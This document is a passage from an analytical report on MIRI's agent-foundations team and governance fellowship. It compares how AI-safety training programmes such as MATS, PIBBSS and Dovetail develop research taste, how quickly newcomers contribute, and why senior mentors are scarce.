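During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, readers asked which of its past projects had succeeded. An employee, speaking personally, called the agent-foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because it had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become foundational in discussions of agency. The employee thought a later research push had also been the right bet but had led to essentially nothing. This favourable judgement of the team came from inside MIRI, and the employee didn't list the ideas or say who had taken them up, so it doesn't outweigh the outside reviews.

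The employee also thought that projects there could succeed only if someone with a clear, ambitious vision owned them. Agent foundations lost that kind of support when Soares and Yudkowsky turned to other work.

### The technical governance fellowship

MIRI put much more effort into hiring for its new priorities. In April 2024 its technical governance team, which studies how governments could verify and enforce limits on AI, had two members, Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and MIRI wanted five to eight by the end of the year. Aaron Scher and Joe Collman had joined by September. Later that year MIRI wrote that its "hard work in finding the right people" was paying off. So MIRI could add staff when it tried, at least when it was looking for a different kind of expertise.

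In December 2025 the governance team announced a research fellowship for the following spring or summer, partly to find full-time staff. Fellows would earn $1,200 a week for eight weeks. They could choose a project from a list or design their own, and the team would guide their work. One suggested project was to find which hardware signals best reveal that a computer is training an AI model when its owner is trying to hide it. Another was to study past arms-control treaties for measures that might help distrustful countries cooperate.

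At 40 hours a week, the fellowship came to 320 hours, compared with 400 for MIRI's ten-week internship in 2018. Only the fellowship's first week had to be in person, in Berkeley, so the governance team evidently thought it could supervise and assess people mostly remotely. For agent foundations, MIRI had instead brought interns and summer fellows together with its staff. The difference is consistent with agent foundations depending more on personal contact, but remote work had also become much more common since the pandemic.

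For the fellowship, MIRI wanted people who cared deeply about existential risk, already had experience in research or policy, and could work on their own for long stretches. It could not sponsor visas. The application took 45 to 60 minutes, and when a reader suggested a shorter first stage, the organisers replied that they needed written answers even for the initial screening. As in agent foundations, MIRI wanted self-directed people who shared its concerns, and found them hard to judge from a CV. The main difference was that the governance team could offer a list of defined projects.

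The organisers told a reader of Brewer and Barnett's announcement that they wanted 5 to 20 fellows, depending on the strength of the applicants, and might split them into several small groups. MIRI does not appear to have published how many people applied, how many it accepted or whether it hired any of them. MIRI's *Summary* of the governance team's papers for a 2026 machine-learning conference includes one by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari on detecting hidden AI training. The paper's subject is close to the suggested project on hardware signals, but that alone does not show that the paper came from the fellowship.

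### Whether MIRI will resume the research

In December 2025, *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* said that MIRI still supported "a small amount" of in-house technical alignment work, but did not describe it. The new staff MIRI planned to hire were for communications and governance.

A lack of money is probably not preventing MIRI from rebuilding the agent-foundations team. MIRI expected to end 2024, the year it closed the team, with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. In early 2026 it received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), these gifts and the December fundraiser roughly tripled its reserves and would let it hire more confidently. The announcement did not mention agent foundations, and MIRI does not seem to have announced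 any plan to resume the programme since. The latest posts it listed in September 2026 included policy memos, a new channel for AI news and a giveaway of 1,000 copies of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

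## How other training programmes compare

Since about 2022, other organisations have trained people for AI safety research, including a few in agent foundations. If their newcomers to agent foundations became productive quickly, MIRI's difficulty would seem less likely to come from the subject itself. If programmes in empirical research had the same shortages as MIRI, a skill needed only in agent foundations would explain less of that difficulty.

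MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs newcomers with established researchers from every branch of AI safety. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) does the same for people who mostly have doctorates in fields such as physics, neuroscience and philosophy. Dovetail works only on agent foundations. Its leader, Alex Altair, is a former MIRI fellow and MATS scholar, according to Dovetail's *Contributors*. All the figures below come from the programmes themselves.

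| Programme | Length | People | Contact with mentors | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2023 | 4 weeks remote, 8 weeks in Berkeley, 4 more months for some | 60 scholars, 15 mentors | Often 1 to 2 hours a week | Research plans and ten-minute talks, with first papers usually expected from the extra months |
| PIBBSS, summer 2024 | 3 months in London | 12 fellows | No hours given | One full paper, with several projects heading for publication |
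| Dovetail, winter 2024–25 | 3 months, then extended | 4 fellows | Weekly group meetings | Four explanations of existing work, two posts with small results, two opinion pieces |
| Dovetail, winter 2025–26 | 10 weeks, up to a year for some | At least 7 fellows | 2 to 5 meetings a week planned | At least five talks and one paper with new theorems |
| Dovetail, summer 2026 | 10 weeks | 4 to 6 planned | 2 to 5 meetings a week planned | A write-up from each fellow planned |

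### Gains in research taste

MATS set out to develop research taste and tried to measure it. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, describes taste as a quality that includes knowing which assumptions to question and when to drop a line of research. MIRI wanted much the same quality in its recruits.

After the eight weeks in Berkeley, scholars rated how much the programme had improved their research skills, on a scale from 1 (no change) to 10 (a significant increase). The average was 6.9 for revising their research direction independently and 5.9 for working out how their research might make AI safer. MATS had no comparison group and did not ask these questions at the start, so the ratings show only how much scholars felt they had improved.

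Mentors rated the scholars' current ability to steer their own research at 7.1 on average, where a 7 meant that a scholar could typically find and pursue fruitful directions without help. If the mentors were right, the average scholar finished the summer with much of the ability to work independently that MIRI had found scarce. But mentors applied different standards, and some did not answer the survey.

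The scholars may also have arrived with much of this ability. MATS accepted 69 of 461 applicants, many of whom had to complete demanding tasks first. One mentor asked applicants whether "Bayesian expected utility maximizer", an agent that always picks the action with the best average result by its own probabilities, is the "True Name" of a generally powerful intelligence. A good answer requires judgement about which definitions capture something important, so this mentor was apparently testing applicants for taste before the training began.

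Sixty-one per cent of scholars said that at least half the value of the programme came from their mentor. One thought they would have chosen far less promising work without their mentor's taste. However, a person can follow someone else's taste for a summer without acquiring it. Another scholar credited their peers, who talked about their research all day and quickly told each other which approaches would fail. This scholar guessed that these conversations had improved their research iteration "perhaps by a factor of 3". If newcomers can teach each other this much, a field needs fewer experts than a strict apprenticeship would require.

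PIBBSS also relied on mentors' opinions. Six of the eight who gave a rating scored their project's outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher. The organisers said the research in 2024 was more sophisticated and complete because that year's fellows were more senior, which suggests that choosing experienced people mattered at least as much as what they learned in London.

### How quickly newcomers contributed to agent foundations

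Agent foundations was a small part of MATS. According to MATS's *Summer 2023*, about a third of that summer's projects were evaluations or demonstrations of what AI systems can do, and a fifth tried to explain the inner workings of neural networks. Agent foundations was among the remaining topics. The mentors included John Wentworth, whose writing from the 2019 summer fellows programme MIRI had highlighted. Rocket and colleagues did not report separate ratings or results for scholars in agent foundations, so the averages mostly describe people who could use experiments to find out when they were wrong.

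In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. MATS reported that 49 per cent of respondents were working or interning on making AI systems safe, and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. People who had left the field may have been less likely to reply. One respondent was working with MIRI's team on "prosaic agent foundations", roughly agent foundations applied to AI built with present methods.

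Thomas Larsen learned from Wentworth in the summer of 2022 and from Soares the following winter. In a testimonial for MATS, he said he had learned more than three times as fast as he would have by studying infra-Bayesianism on his own. This is close to the comparison needed to test the tacit-skill explanation, between learning from people and learning from papers. But Larsen could only guess how he would have fared alone, and MATS had an interest in publishing a favourable guess. He also said the programme had given him a much deeper view of the alignment problem, so his outlook changed along with his skill. He now works at the AI Futures Project, which is known more for forecasting than for mathematics.

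The PIBBSS fellow closest to agent foundations was probably Magdalena Wache. She worked on factored space models, a mathematical account of cause and effect between coarse and detailed descriptions of the same system. PIBBSS was impressed by how quickly she produced a polished full paper. The models already existed under an earlier name, finite factored sets, so she was clarifying and extending the idea, not discovering it. Another fellow, Mateusz Bagiński, investigated what drives goal-achieving thought and published his work unfinished. PIBBSS highlighted one job offer, a postdoctoral post for Agustín Martínez Suñé, which followed a project on safety guarantees for agents built from language models.

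Altair's first cohort at Dovetail moved more slowly. He accepted three of 14 applicants and added someone from a project he had led at AI Safety Camp, another training programme. The four fellows worked roughly 250 hours each at $25 an hour, which is more time than MIRI's 18-day summer course took and less than its ten-week internship. Dovetail published no papers from the first three months because, in Altair's view, the group had no results yet. He wrote that it "still takes about three months to on-board people", as it had at AI Safety Camp.

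Altair attributed the lack of papers partly to the subject. In empirical work, a group can train a small model, run an experiment and write a coherent paper within three months, even if the result is unexpected. A failed attempt at a theorem rarely gives a newcomer as much to publish. But he also called it partly "a skill issue on my part". He had produced no result of his own in three years of research, could not keep up with four separate projects, and knew of other people who had got similar results in three months. He had also encouraged the fellows to spend time writing explanations of existing work. Because Altair was not sure that he was an expert, his fellows' progress is weak evidence of how fast people learn from one.

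In 2025 Dovetail received a grant from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British government funder, and advertised ten-week fellowships that it could extend to a year. Dovetail estimated in the notice that people take about six weeks to learn enough concepts to see how they relate to the research problems. Contributing something new requires more than this, so the estimate is compatible with Altair's three months.

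One member of the next cohort, Santiago Cifuentes, started in November 2025 and finished a paper with new theorems by 4 February 2026. It extends a result by Richens and colleagues, who had shown that anyone who can set goals for a sufficiently capable agent and watch what it does can work out how its environment behaves. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent can aim for the door to open either at most *k* times in 100 pulls or more than *k* times, and its first move reveals which it has chosen. A capable agent chooses whichever is more likely. If the true probability is 30 per cent, the agent's choice switches when *k* is around 30, so an observer who tries different values of *k* can estimate the probability from the agent's choices alone.

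The original proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and can see the whole state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. An agent that chooses at random will sometimes pick the less likely goal, but if it is close enough to optimal, it must still favour the more likely goal whenever the difference in likelihood is large. He also proved a version in which the agent has to be good at far fewer goals.

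This is a counterexample to the idea that newcomers to agent foundations need a long apprenticeship before they can contribute. But Cifuentes had a lot of help choosing the problem. Dovetail's notice had suggested adapting the same result by finding a more plausible set of goals, and the earlier proof gave him a method to modify. In 2013, Yudkowsky had expected that outside mathematicians could speed up the last part of a problem once somebody had posed it well. Cifuentes also hoped to find a more general definition of a world model, which is closer to what MIRI wanted from its recruits, but his paper does not show how long it takes to learn to do that kind of work.

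Most of the other talks Dovetail announced for early 2026 were broader, such as an introduction to computational mechanics, and at least some of these projects mainly explained existing work. Still, Dovetail seems to have grown a little more optimistic. It warned in its 2025 notice that results take longer than ten weeks, but in 2026 it applied the warning only to "big results".

Alfred Harwood had the clearest later career in agent foundations. He has a doctorate in physics and became interested in the subject after joining AI Safety Camp in January 2024. By September 2025, Dovetail was advertising him as a co-leader of its fellows. If he was a good choice for the role, someone with a strong scientific background can go from newcomer to supervisor in under two years.

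Dovetail's 2026 fellowship was open only to people in Britain. It had to finish by mid-August, so it is too early to know what its fellows will do next. Dovetail told applicants that "no one is an expert in agent foundations" and asked for mathematical maturity instead. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) passed the advertisement on to its mathematicians and told them they needed no experience in AI safety. MIRI had asked recruits for a close match in research taste, whereas Dovetail was prepared to teach more of what MIRI had tried to select for.

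### The shortage of senior mentors

Empirical AI safety research has better feedback than agent foundations and far more trainees, but its employers complain of a similar shortage of senior researchers. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. He concluded that many talented junior people were entering the field, but that organisations could not absorb them because too few senior researchers were available as supervisors. Even an organisation with money could add only a few juniors per senior researcher before supervision suffered.

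According to Teichman, employers hired very selectively and preferred people who could work with little guidance from the start. They relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they knew. MIRI had hired in much the same way. Teichman described research taste as perhaps "the most essential and elusive skill" for technical researchers to develop. Some employers found a three-month fellowship too short to tell whether someone could work independently or did well only under close supervision.

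This might suggest that every branch of AI safety depends on apprenticeship. Junior researchers need someone experienced to tell them when to abandon an experiment, and each expert has limited time. In that case, MIRI was right that its skill passed through personal contact, but wrong if it thought this was special to its field. Teichman made a similar observation about policy work, where people learn about political timing and relationships through internships because reading alone cannot teach them.

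The interviews could equally reflect a shortage of managers. Supervision includes setting deadlines, noticing when a junior researcher is stuck and giving feedback on drafts, and a competent manager can do much of this without being an outstanding scientist. The former MIRI recruiter said the institute needed self-directed people because its management was weak. An organisation with too few managers will want such people whether or not its research requires a tacit skill. Teichman also found that some larger organisations could supervise more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

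MATS had some evidence on how much of a mentor's work other people could do. In 2023 it employed five coaches to help scholars with planning, productivity and choosing between projects, and 49 of the 60 scholars met one at least once. Rocket and colleagues asked those scholars how much of this help their mentor could have given with more time. Half said some of it, 35 per cent said little or none, and only 15 per cent said nearly all. The coaches therefore gave some useful help that mentors could not have given even with more time. But the median scholar valued the coaching at $750, so it probably solved only a small part of the problem. A better test would give some teams a good research manager and others an extra senior scientist, and compare how many juniors each could train.

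Teichman warned that his report was a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. He did not say how many interviewees mentioned each problem or whether any of them worked on agent foundations. MATS also runs fellowships, so it had reason to welcome the finding that employers value them. But the report is consistent with MATS's earlier experience. In 2023, MATS already regarded mentors' time as its main constraint and had turned away only about two people who offered to mentor.

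### Differences from MIRI's programmes

Direct comparisons with MIRI are unreliable because the programmes selected different kinds of people. PIBBSS mostly took experienced researchers, while MIRI's summer courses took many students. Altair turned down some people because they were too advanced for him to help and others because their mathematics was too weak. MATS wrote that it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

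Funding and each programme's purpose also affected what people produced. MATS can now fund people for much longer than MIRI funded its interns, and says that over 80 per cent of its fellows receive an extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS trains people for the whole field, so a scholar who takes a job elsewhere counts as a success, whereas MIRI mostly wanted researchers for itself. Not all scholars who stay in the field have jobs. MATS found that 61 per cent of the scholars in its spring 2024 extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months, but only 6 per cent were at technical safety organisations, and 17 per cent had not yet found employment.

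The newer programmes also benefited from MIRI's work. Their students could read a decade of its public research and the explanations others had since written, which would have made onboarding faster even if the teaching was no better. Some of their teachers had also been at MIRI. Altair had been a fellow there, and Evan Hubinger, a MATS mentor in 2023, had been an intern.
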